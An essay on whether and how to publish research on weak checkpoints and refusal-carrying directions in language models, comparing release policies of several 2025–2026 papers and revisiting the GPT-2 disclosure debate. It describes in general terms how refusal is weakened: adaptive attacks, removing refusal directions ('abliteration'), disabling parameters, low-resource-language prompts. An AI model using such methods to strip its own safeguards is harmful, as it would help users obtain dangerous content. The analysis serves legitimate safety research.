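# Dual-Use Risk in Publishing Research on Weak Checkpoints and Refusal Carriers

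## What refusal carriers and weak checkpoints are

Refusal is a language model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. A chat model will usually turn down a request for help with a weapon, for example, because its developer trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. To learn how robust this tendency is, researchers have begun to look for the stages of training at which attacks succeed most often and the parts of the model's internal activity on which refusal depends. Developers can use the findings to test and repair a model, but others can use them to stop it from refusing. This research is therefore dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm, and the practical question is how much of it to publish and in what form.

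Refusal is one of several protections. Companies that host their own models also filter requests and answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that the filters on its Fable 5.1 model would go on blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". But anyone can download and change the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of an open-weight model. Whoever runs such a model can leave out the filters, and Labunets (2026) points out in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that access to the weights also makes it possible to alter the protections inside the model.

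### How researchers measure refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard version, using a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of which are text-only. An attack method produces test cases for a behaviour, the model answers each one, and a classifier marks the answer 1 if it shows the harmful behaviour and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the average of these marks.

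Two papers can follow this procedure and still produce rates that aren't comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the scoring methods of earlier papers, changing the length at which evaluators cut off a model's answers could shift the rate by up to 30%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) counts any answer without stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" as a success, so even gibberish raises the rate. The paper also reports a separate harmfulness score.

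Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through what a fallible judge does to the result. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, then the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are still 0.6 and 0.46, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The same could happen with two saved versions of one model if their answers differ enough in style. The number of tries also affects the measured rate. If each try has a 1-in-100 chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues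 criticise a published comparison that compared a best-of-392 figure with a single-try figure.

When testing for weak points in refusal, the most important choice is whether to use adaptive or replayed attacks. An evaluator builds an adaptive attack afresh against the model under test. A replayed attack is rerun from earlier work on another model, or on another version of the same model. Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for prompt injection, a related problem in which hostile instructions sit inside text that a model reads while doing a task. Averaged over the defences on one small model, the highest success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. For refusal itself,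 *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes two defences under which refusal fell to 0.00 once the attacker adapted to them.

Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones, but attack success measures only the first. Over-refusal means declining safe requests because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts, including questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to kill time at an airport. Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released that year, fully refused 38% of the prompts under its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). It partly refused another 21.6%, mixing a refusal with some sort of answer. *XSTest* also notes that a model that refused every prompt would be harmless but useless.

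### Checkpoints and carriers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Developers save checkpoints to avoid losing the whole run in a crash and to compare stages of training. Some developers also publish them, and Labunets measured refusal across released checkpoints of the open-weight model OLMo 2. A weak checkpoint is one at which attacks on refusal succeed more often than at other checkpoints. Any difficulty in comparing attack success rates therefore also applies to identifying weak checkpoints.

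A refusal carrier is a direction, or a small set of directions, in a model's internal activity that affects whether the model refuses. While a model processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each word or fragment of a word (2,048 numbers in the small model that Labunets studied), and each layer of the network revises the list. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers, and the model's activity can lie more or less along it, as a ship's course can be more or less northerly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tied refusal to one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. A carrier is attack-sensitive if an attack or an intervention readily changes refusal through it.

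More recent work has complicated the single-direction account without overturning it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and, in parallel, more harmless ones. Joad and colleagues liken this to a single control knob. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

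If the same mechanism controls both refusal and over-refusal, a developer who makes a model harder to attack may simply be strengthening that mechanism, which would also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

### One model, followed through training

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect throughout a training run. The paper, posted in April and revised in May, is a useful case for the publication question because they measure weak checkpoints and refusal carriers together and name the risk of doing so in their ethics section.

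The team fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2023, in two separate runs of 500 steps each. One run was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a large set of chat conversations. The other used Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a defence that Mazeika and colleagues introduced along with HarmBench. R2D2 keeps a pool of attack prompts, 180 in this case, and at every step optimises a few of them against the current model. It trains the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while ordinary chat training continues. In the loss, which training minimises, each of the two adversarial terms has half the weight of the chat term.

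Lan and colleagues then examined five checkpoints from each run: steps 50, 100, 250 and 500, and an early reference checkpoint, the first at which the model refused steadily (step 30 for R2D2, step 5 for the ordinary run). They replayed the same HarmBench attacks against all of them and measured over-refusal with XSTest, counting partial refusals too. They also built adaptive attacks against the R2D2 model at steps 50, 250 and 500, using two automated methods on 400 behaviours. To test helpfulness, they gave selected checkpoints 60 harmless prompts, covering everyday help, reasoning, writing, extraction and coding, plus some safe prompts from XSTest. Three annotators scored the answers without knowing which checkpoint had produced them, giving 2 for a clearly helpful answer, 1 for a partly helpful one, and 0 for a refusal, an empty reply or a wrong answer.

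The results for the R2D2 model were as follows. The adaptive column gives the stronger of the two attack methods.

| Checkpoint | Replayed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | Answers at least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (step 30) | 0.000 | not run | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Step 50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Step 100 | 0.000 | not run | 1.000 | not reported |
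| Step 250 | 0.035 | 0.415 | 0.664 | 0.633 |
| Step 500 | 0.250 | 0.613 | 0.228 | 0.867 |

Step 250 looks nearly as strong as step 50 when tested with replayed attacks, which succeeded in about 14 of 400 attempts. Against the same weights, the weaker adaptive method succeeded 15.8% of the time, and the stronger one succeeded in about 166 of 400 attempts, roughly twelve times as many as the replayed attacks. A reader who saw only the replayed results would wrongly class step 250 as a strong checkpoint. All three tests rank step 50 strongest and step 500 weakest, but the replayed attacks give a misleading measure of how much the checkpoints differ.

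Lan and colleagues still had a good reason to replay attacks. When the attacks stay fixed, any change in the rate comes from the model, which makes it possible to follow the model through training. However, a checkpoint late in the run faces attacks that nobody made for it, and Lan and colleagues state that the replayed figures do not estimate the worst case.

Replayed attacks, the only test run on both models, succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against the ordinary model at every checkpoint. The ordinary model's replayed attack success stayed between 0.505 and 0.640. Comparing its 0.578 at step 500 with the R2D2 model's 0.613 under adaptive attacks doesn't show that the defence achieved nothing, because nobody built adaptive attacks against the ordinary model, and their success rate might have been much higher.

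On a third measure, the StrongREJECT benchmark, which gives credit only for useful harmful information, the R2D2 model scored 0.126 at the reference checkpoint, even though replayed attack success there was zero. Its score rose to 0.264 by step 500. Some of the 0.126 may be scoring error, but it still does not fit well with the idea that attacks cannot succeed at the reference checkpoint.

Of the three checkpoints that faced adaptive attacks, step 50 looks the safest, since neither attack method succeeded even once. It also refused every safe prompt in XSTest and all 60 prompts in the usefulness check. Both results have the same cause, which is that the model refused requests indiscriminately. By step 500 the model was at least partly helpful on 52 of the 60 prompts, but the attacks were also working. Only 15 of its 60 answers were clearly helpful, though R2D2 accounts for little of this,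 since the ordinary model gave only 13.

Other researchers have also found apparent safety gains that came with over-refusal. *HARC* (2026) compares against a defence whose attack success rate stayed at zero under sustained attack on the model's weights, but only because the model already refused nearly all inputs. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adversarial training cut attack success on one benchmark from 11.5% to about 2–3% in an eight-billion-parameter model and from 20.1% to about 1% in a three-billion-parameter model. Refusal of harmless prompts that looked like attacks rose from at most 22% in either model to 74–84% in the larger and 90–94% in the smaller. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* describes a repair that raised refusal of harmful requests to 0.98 and over-refusal to 0.66.

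Such high over-refusal is probably due more to these training methods than to an unavoidable tradeoff. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on prompts touching its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Still, an attack success rate published without an over-refusal rate is weak evidence of whether a checkpoint is strong.

### What happened to the carrier

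Lan and colleagues use a stricter definition of carrier than the general one. They count a direction only if disturbing it barely changes the model's predictions on safe prompts, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of at most 0.10. This excludes directions that affect refusal only because they affect the model's outputs in general.

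In the R2D2 run the best carrier stayed in roughly the same part of the network through step 100. By step 250 it had moved to a quite different part. One might guess that a model becomes robust by spreading refusal over many directions, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all, and the team tested for this with the effective rank, defined as

exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of the candidate directions' combined strength that lies along the i-th of a set of perpendicular axes. The value is 1 if one axis accounts for everything and 3 if three axes share it equally. It stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs. Refusal remained close to one-dimensional, and only its location changed.

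How far the directions moved did not predict robustness either. By step 500, they had rotated up to 53 degrees from their starting point in the ordinary run and up to 43 degrees in the R2D2 run, yet the ordinary model was easier to attack. Identifying a weak checkpoint therefore seems to require attacking it, since measuring how far its directions have rotated is not enough.

To test whether the carriers control refusal, Lan and colleagues intervened on them while the model was answering, once narrowly and once more broadly. At the late checkpoints, this made the model refuse more. The broader intervention at step 500 reduced replayed attack success from 0.250 to 0.000, but it raised over-refusal from 0.228 to 0.968 and lowered the share of at least partly helpful answers from 0.867 to 0.383. The pattern was the same at step 250, where over-refusal rose from 0.664 to 0.988. The narrower intervention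 at step 500 reduced replayed attack success to 0.003 and raised over-refusal only to 0.364. The effects were much weaker in the ordinary run.

At step 50, by contrast, the broader intervention cut the refusal rate on safe prompts from 1.000 to 0.000, but all 60 answers in the usefulness check were empty or nonsensical, and replayed attack success stayed at zero. The intervention therefore neither fixed over-refusal nor gave attackers a way in, although the drop in refusals would look like a fix on an XSTest chart and like an opening to an attacker.

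The study therefore identifies a risk of its method but does not demonstrate a working bypass that uses it. The attacks that succeeded at steps 250 and 500 used published automated techniques and did not rely on the carrier measurements. This is reassuring about these interventions on this model, but not much beyond that. In the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, interventions could both suppress and induce refusal. Lan and colleagues also scored their interventions only with replayed attacks, the test that had already proved too lenient at the late checkpoints.

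The evidence is narrow in other ways, most of them listed in the paper. The study used a single model, now three years old and small by current standards, with one random seed for each kind of training. One seed can't show whether the carrier would move between steps 100 and 250 in a second run, or whether the balance between attack success and over-refusal would shift at the same pace. The R2D2 run took about 187 GPU-hours, so repeating it once or twice would have been manageable. Adaptive attacks covered three checkpoints and two methods. In a check of 60 prompts, a single answer moves the score by nearly 0.02. The carriers are the best from a fixed list of candidates, and a different list might have turned up others.

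### Three kinds of knowledge that could be misused

Lan and colleagues warn in their ethics section that analyses like theirs could help someone identify "weak checkpoints, attack-sensitive carriers, or intervention strategies that alter refusal behavior", so they publish aggregate results and withhold attack material. The warning groups together three things that differ in what an attacker would need to exploit them.

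Someone who knows about a weak checkpoint knows which copy of a model to attack. This is useful only if they can obtain that copy, so the knowledge matters a good deal when developers publish their intermediate checkpoints and very little when they keep them on a private server. In this study, the weakest R2D2 checkpoint was also the most helpful, so a developer choosing among the five would have had good reason to release it. An attacker would then have encountered it without any guidance from a paper.

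Someone who knows about a sensitive carrier knows where in the model's activity refusal can change. To use that knowledge, an attacker needs access to the model's internals, which in practice means an open-weight model or stolen weights. The knowledge may also go out of date quickly. The best carrier at step 100 of the R2D2 run was no longer the best at step 250, and further training by anyone could presumably change which carrier is best again.

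An intervention strategy is a way of acting on a carrier once it has been found. The strategies in this study made the late checkpoints refuse more and made an early one produce nonsense, so as they stand they are poor tools for an attacker. But a strategy is easier to transfer to other models than a carrier's location, which is specific to one set of weights. Anyone with a different open-weight model can measure its carriers and try the same strategy on them.

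## The case for publishing the analysis and withholding attack material

Lan and colleagues could state nearly everything they found without quoting any attack prompts. The late checkpoints of their R2D2 model are easier to attack than the early ones, and replayed attacks badly understate the difference. A developer can use those facts to choose a checkpoint. Someone who wants a harmful answer would get more from a working attack prompt or a copy of the weak checkpoint, neither of which is part of the finding.

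This gives authors a reason to publish the analysis and withhold whatever would save an attacker work. Anyone with computing time and some skill can optimise an attack string, but a published one saves them the whole job. A single string also adds almost nothing to the evidence, since readers want to know how often such strings succeed. In *ADVERSA*, a study of how the guardrails of commercial models hold up over a conversation, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) similarly writes that publishing the exact attack prompts could give "operational uplift to adversarial users without commensurate research benefit". Caution also makes sense because authors can release a withheld file later if a good reason turns up, but can't take back a published one.

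Lan and colleagues describe their aim as "auditability without lowering the cost of misuse". This means that outsiders should be able to check whether the evidence supports the claims, and that misuse should take as much work after publication as before. No paper about weak points could literally meet that second standard, since an attacker can learn where to look first from even a general finding. The standard works better as a test for each item in the release plan.

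### What the plan releases

The paper reports aggregate results for attack success, over-refusal, helpfulness, measurements of the carriers and effects of the interventions. By comparing these measures, a reader can see that the safest-looking checkpoint refuses everything. An attacker learns which checkpoints are weak, and that one automated attack method did much better than the other at step 500 (0.613 against 0.270), but both methods were already public. Outsiders can't use the most sensitive-sounding detail, the location of the best carrier at each checkpoint, because they don't have the weights.

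The figure-source tables hold the numbers behind the plotted curves. They matter because the team replayed attacks against many more checkpoints than the five in the main table. Over this denser series, the R2D2 model's average attack success was 0.114. Straight lines between the five main points would average only about 0.08, if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. The excess could come from the first 30 steps, before the model refused steadily, or from a later peak that the main table misses. A developer would want to know which, and the source tables should show it. An attacker would learn in more detail when the model was weak, but wouldn't have the model.

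The plan also includes "sanitized" code for plotting and for the geometry analysis, presumably with any harmful text removed. The geometry code matters more for checking the results, because the choice of best carrier depends on a scoring rule, a cut-off and a fixed list of candidates. An error in any of them could make the carrier seem to move when it had not. The same code is also the easiest item for an attacker to reuse on a different open-weight model, but the approach isn't new. The team adapted published selection methods, and Joad and colleagues have put the code for their own study of refusal directions online. Lan and colleagues call the intervention code "analysis infrastructure" but leave it off the list of releases, though the formulas are in the appendix.

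Configuration files, training settings and benchmark versions let other researchers check what the team ran and repeat it. An attacker could repeat it too, but would get a model that resists replayed attacks better than an ordinary one. The compute summary lists 642 GPU-hours for the project, including failed and repeated jobs. It leaves out the adaptive attacks because the team could not recover the matching job records. This gap is unfortunate because those attacks produced the paper's most worrying numbers.

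### What the plan withholds

Withholding the raw harmful prompts makes little difference to anyone. The attack tests use public HarmBench behaviours, and a checker can use the benchmark version to find the right ones.

Optimised attack strings are riskier to publish because they are ready to use, and strings made for one model sometimes work on others. Readers checking the results would want the strings mainly to replay them against the original checkpoints. Since those checkpoints are also unavailable, publishing the strings would do little to help these readers but would still be of some use to attackers.

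The harmful completions (the answers the attacks obtained) would be more useful to someone checking the results, because nobody can estimate the judge's errors from a table of rates. They would also help explain the reference checkpoint's puzzling StrongREJECT score. However, these completions are what an attacker wants. A small model from 2023 probably wrote many of them badly, but authors would have to read every one to be sure none was dangerous.

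The unredacted logs would combine prompts, attack strings and completions. An attacker could learn from them which attempts failed before one worked, but someone checking the results could also use them to trace each published rate back to individual answers.

The last items are the trained checkpoints and adapters (small sets of added weights that hold the result of fine-tuning). Someone checking the study could use them to remeasure the carriers and run tests the study lacks, such as adaptive attacks on the ordinary model. An attacker would get a model whose weak points the paper has already described. Publishing that description is much safer while the model stays private, so the decisions to publish one and release the other depend on each other.

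Lan and colleagues promise that any later release of checkpoints will come with access controls and usage terms suited to the risk, but they don't specify them. These might resemble the conditions on *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a tool for testing how firmly models refuse dangerous biology requests. Its licence prohibits harmful use, and users must sign an attestation to see the most sensitive tier of content. At least one conference also expects authors to release high-risk models only with safeguards such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, according to a checklist reprinted in *Unlocking the Duality between Flow and Field Matching* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject.

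### Auditing a claim and reproducing it

Lan and colleagues give readers enough to audit their aggregate claims, which means checking that the published evidence supports them, but not to reproduce the results by running the experiment again. They write that readers can audit the claims from the released tables, code and configuration data, but that retraining or re-evaluation "would require rerunning the training and evaluation pipeline".

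The tables in the paper already allow some auditing. Annotators scored each answer to a harmless prompt 0, 1 or 2, so the mean score has to satisfy

mean = (share scoring at least 1) + (share scoring 2).

For the R2D2 model at step 500, this gives 0.867 + 0.250 = 1.117, the published mean. The sum matches the published mean, within rounding, in all twelve conditions for which the tables give one.

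A similar check suggests that the team tested the interventions on 320 cases, 80 fewer than the 400 behaviours used for the baseline attack success rates. With the narrower intervention, the rate at step 500 is 0.0031. That can't come from 400 cases, because one success would give 0.0025 and two would give 0.0050. One success in 320 does give 0.0031, and 320 also fits every other intervention rate in the table.

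In the worst case, attacks at baseline succeeded in as many of the 80 missing cases as possible. At step 500 the baseline had 100 successes, so 20 would remain among the other 320 cases, a rate of 0.0625. The narrower intervention still brought this down to 0.0031, so the main result holds. At step 250, though, the baseline had only 14 successes, which could all be among the missing cases. The tables alone can't establish that the narrower intervention reduced attack success at step 250, or that the broader one did so for the ordinary model at step 500, where the reported rate fell from 0.5775 to 0.4875.

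The true effect of the mismatch is probably much smaller, but settling this requires case-by-case records. A list of the judge's verdicts with all the text removed would be enough, and it would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. Lan and colleagues say only that they will withhold "unredacted" logs, so their policy allows such a list, and including it would improve the plan.

Auditing can't catch every error, because the tables could be consistent even if the judge had misread the answers or the training run had been a fluke. Another team could test for a fluke by reproducing the study, since the base model, chat data, benchmark, attack methods and settings are all public. But that team would have to optimise new attack strings and train new weak checkpoints, and would end up with much the same material that the first team withheld. Withholding it therefore creates the same extra work for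 honest researchers as for attackers. A large laboratory could easily do that work, but a doctoral student may not be able to, and the result may then go unchecked.

The two aims can conflict within one paper. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of the internal mechanisms behind refusal, promises in its ethics statement to focus on "aggregate scientific findings" because others could misuse the analysis. The reproducibility statement directly below lists intervention protocols, evaluation prompts and results for each configuration among the details the paper provides.

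### How other papers divide the material

Papers on refusal from 2025 and 2026 differ more in what they release than in how they describe the risk. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of reducing over-refusal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) examines refusal in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have little training text.

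In two other papers, the researchers themselves removed refusal from models. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), Carleo, Liguori and colleagues removed it from coding models so that the models would write insecure code, which can serve as training data for vulnerability detectors. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) presents a detector for models whose refusal has been removed ("abliterated" models).

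| Work | Made public | Held back | Reasons and requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Aggregate results; planned release of tables, analysis code and settings | Harmful prompts and completions, attack strings, unredacted logs, attack-sensitive checkpoints | Allow auditing without making misuse cheaper |
| Joad and colleagues | Results and code | Nothing named | Focus on analysis; use existing benchmarks; stress the limits of the technique |
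| Son and colleagues | Results | Nothing named | Use the findings responsibly |
| Yuan and colleagues | Results and both benchmarks, including unsafe prompts | Nothing named | Methods are for false refusals only; releases should have cautious defaults and usage guidelines |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, conversation logs, scores and an attacker model | Attack prompts, available on request; two of five test objectives, with summaries for verified researchers | Exact prompts help attackers more than research |
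| Ivanova | Code, translated datasets and sample harmful prompts | Nothing named | Reproducibility; the prompts come from existing benchmarks; treat them as illustrations |
| Carleo and colleagues | Scoring tools and aggregate results | Altered models, the scripts for altering them, insecure code samples | An "asymmetric release" |
| *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* | Aggregate results and a training recipe for evading the detector | Altered models and raw harmful outputs | A reproducible audit helps defenders more than the recipe helps attackers |

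Carleo and colleagues come closest to the policy of Lan and colleagues, since both release the means of measurement and withhold the models. Owiredu-Ashley does nearly the reverse, withholding the prompts that worked but listing among the paper's releases a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write such prompts without refusing. Anyone able to run that model could presumably produce new ones. Each log entry, as the paper describes it, includes the attacker's prompt, so the public logs must either omit the prompts or contain what the policy withholds. Researchers can ask the author for the full material, and summaries of the two hidden objectives go to "verified AI safety researchers", though the policy doesn't specify who verifies them. Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the companies whose models the study tested, on the grounds that the weaknesses were already well known.

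The low-resource-language study is a hard case for withholding. Ivanova found that the model, with no intervention, complied with 92.0% of harmful prompts in Tajik and 87.9% in Bashkir, against 4.9% in English. A translated prompt is therefore close to a working attack, and Ivanova concedes that printing examples could "lower the barrier to misuse in exactly the languages" with the least protection. But others need to see the translations to check them, because they were made by machine and Ivanova, who has no native command of the target languages, reviewed them using Russian, Turkish and Farsi. If the Bashkir text is garbled, the model may have complied because it didn't recognise the request as harmful, and only a Bashkir reader could find that out. Printing harmless examples and sharing the harmful ones on request would have kept most of the benefit of letting others check. But anyone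 can use a translation service, so the printed examples save an attacker only a few minutes.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* has the most careful justification in the table. It argues that the evasion requires full control of a model that the attacker already holds, and that defenders gain more from a documented failure of the detector. Because its recipe is new, it rejects the excuse, often used for other releases, that the harmful technique is already common. One can dispute its case for release, but the argument at least addresses the particular item released.

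Some authors withhold only part of one kind of material. *Mood Matters* (2026), which traces a weakness in refusal to the grammatical form of a request, withholds the full list of reworded harmful prompts. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) includes a few harmful outputs as illustrations. Authors tend to restrict code less. The code is public for *SafeEvo*, in which Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) follow refusal across training checkpoints, much as Lan and colleagues do. They found that disabling less than 1% of the parameters in three models raised attack success from 33–48% to 88–91%. These models had not yet had any safety training and already refused only some of the time.

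### What defensive framing consists of

Authors choose how to present their work as well as which files to release, and in this field they nearly always present it as defence. They usually start by stating a purpose. Lan and colleagues write that their study is for "defensive evaluation and measurement", and *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), on how models withhold or release an answer, describes its main contribution as diagnostic. A stated purpose shows reviewers what the authors meant to do, but it doesn't change what others can do with the results. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* acknowledges this when it calls for access policies on any stronger tools that follow.

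The choice of metrics matters more, because it changes what readers learn. Yuan and colleagues tested their over-refusal remedies on both safe and unsafe prompts. In one model, the most permissive remedy raised compliance with safe prompts from 86.8% to 96.4% and compliance with unsafe prompts from 28.5% to 44.0%. The increase on unsafe prompts is a reason for developers to avoid the remedy and for attackers to use it. Reporting both results was still the right choice. A developer who saw only the safe-prompt result might deploy the remedy without knowing that it also made the model comply with more unsafe prompts, while an attacker could discover this by trying it.

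Calls for responsible use are common and easy to write. Son and colleagues encourage responsible use, and *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* strongly discourages misuse. Neither appeal binds anyone, but a licence like the one for *BioRefusalAudit* at least creates an obligation that somebody could try to enforce.

Authors also limit their claims. Lan and colleagues state that their results do not establish robustness to adaptive attacks and that their interventions are not a deployable defence. These caveats help keep developers from relying on a model that only looks safe, but they do less to prevent misuse. Joad and colleagues list their emphasis on the "limitations and brittleness of linear control" as one way they reduce the risk. However, one intervention in the same paper turned 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals of harmful prompts into non-refusals, depending on the model. They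 warn mainly that such interventions are too coarse to serve as a safety mechanism, but that coarseness doesn't matter to someone who wants the model to stop refusing altogether.

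## The case for publishing everything

Taken to its conclusion, the argument for full release would have Lan and colleagues publish their attack strings, logs and checkpoints along with their tables. It comes largely from computer security and has four separate premises:

1. Capable attackers will find a weakness whether or not anyone publishes it.
2. Defenders have less time than attackers, so they need working code as well as a description.
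3. Secrets about weaknesses are hard to keep, and they give people false confidence.
4. Science needs replication, and researchers can't replicate work if they can't get hold of the materials.

The positive reasons to publish are that defenders and other researchers need the findings. If attackers will find a weakness anyway, publishing it does little harm, but that alone is no reason to publish. The point about secrecy is an objection to withholding findings. Each of these premises can hold for one kind of finding and fail for another.

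### The dispute over GPT-2

In AI, the argument goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs at a time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI released a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the largest with selected partners. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

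The next day, Howard (2019) set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Training a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign power planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay this, but many of the small organisations that might want to detect or answer the campaign could not. Howard also saw value in having a few months to prepare, and ended undecided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that OpenAI was right to withhold the model because fake media had never been so easy to generate.

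A team at the University of Washington then built Grover to write fake news articles. The model could also tell its own articles from human-written ones with 92–97% accuracy. *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019, in The Gradient) gives three reasons for releasing it. First, existing generators were too poor and too hard to steer to do much damage. Second, a serious adversary could train a larger one, since the biggest Grover model had cost only $35,000. Third, researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors.

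The team was more cautious in practice than this suggests. It published the smaller models openly but at first gave the largest only to research teams that applied, and approved more than 30 of them. Zellers called this vetting "far from ideal", partly because the team had made up the rules by itself, and wanted shared norms that would discourage releasing attacks before there were defences. The point about poor generators was a judgement about the models of 2019, and it would not support releasing a good generator.

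Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount that Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 by arguing that such models were not dangerous. In September 2019 his own team released CTRL, a slightly larger model, in full. Socher now accepted that these models carried dangers, but he treated this as a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, where "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can expose and guard against misuse. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, also argued that openness and replicability are "central aspects of the scientific ethos". They had outside experts review the release beforehand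 and worked through possible misuses. They also attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, tried to show that partial release was futile by replicating GPT-2. They and their colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that the students had no previous experience in language modelling, that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and that the resulting model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most test datasets. They concluded that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could do the same. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

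The replication is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the students adapted code that the Grover team had published, reused most of its settings, and trained on computing power that Google provided. The Grover team had justified its release partly by saying that replication was easy, and the release then made the next replication easier. Researchers who publish because somebody else could do the same work help make that work easier to do.

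Replicating a model is also different from publishing it. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had released a full-size version. The students released theirs soon afterwards, about six months after the original announcement. OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model could gain time, and it did. A well-funded attacker could have trained a private copy during those months, but an attacker without money or expertise had to wait for somebody to publish one.

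The benefit to defenders was also modest. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, along with a detector that caught about 95% of its output. If 100 of every 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones. OpenAI judged the detector too inaccurate to use alone and acknowledged that releasing it would help people evade detection.

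However, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by then, and the students' work proved useful to science. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the students' reconstruction of the training dataset nearly 500,000 times a month. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*). Even so, the episode is a poor test of full release, because the model was probably too limited to do much harm under any policy.

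### The reasoning from computer security

The GPT-2 dispute was about a model's abilities, while a finding about refusal concerns a flaw in a protection. In that respect, the comparison with computer security fits refusal research better than it fit GPT-2.

Security researchers often publish a flaw together with proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates it. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 80 papers on the security of language technology, explains why. Criminals and hostile states have a strong incentive to turn a published description into a working attack. Defenders are busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance, and may never find time to rebuild the attack and test their systems against it. Published code saves defenders that work, while determined attackers would have written the code anyway.

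Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7 as evidence of the difference in speed. It found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. This shows that defenders have little time. But the attacks came after disclosure, and code published on the first day helps only defenders who can use it that day, so the same figure could also support giving defenders a head start.

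The argument against secrecy is that it amounts to "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to know about a weakness. Lent and colleagues write that most of the security community rejects this approach because such secrets are hard to keep, create a false sense of security and conflict with scientific transparency. The false sense of security can last a long time because an attacker who finds the flaw independently has no reason to announce it.

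Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, though. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Swire, who contrasted open-source software with military defences. Flaws in widely used software tend to come out anyway, and outside programmers can help fix them. But an army keeps the location of its land mines secret, because it would learn little from outsiders by publishing it.

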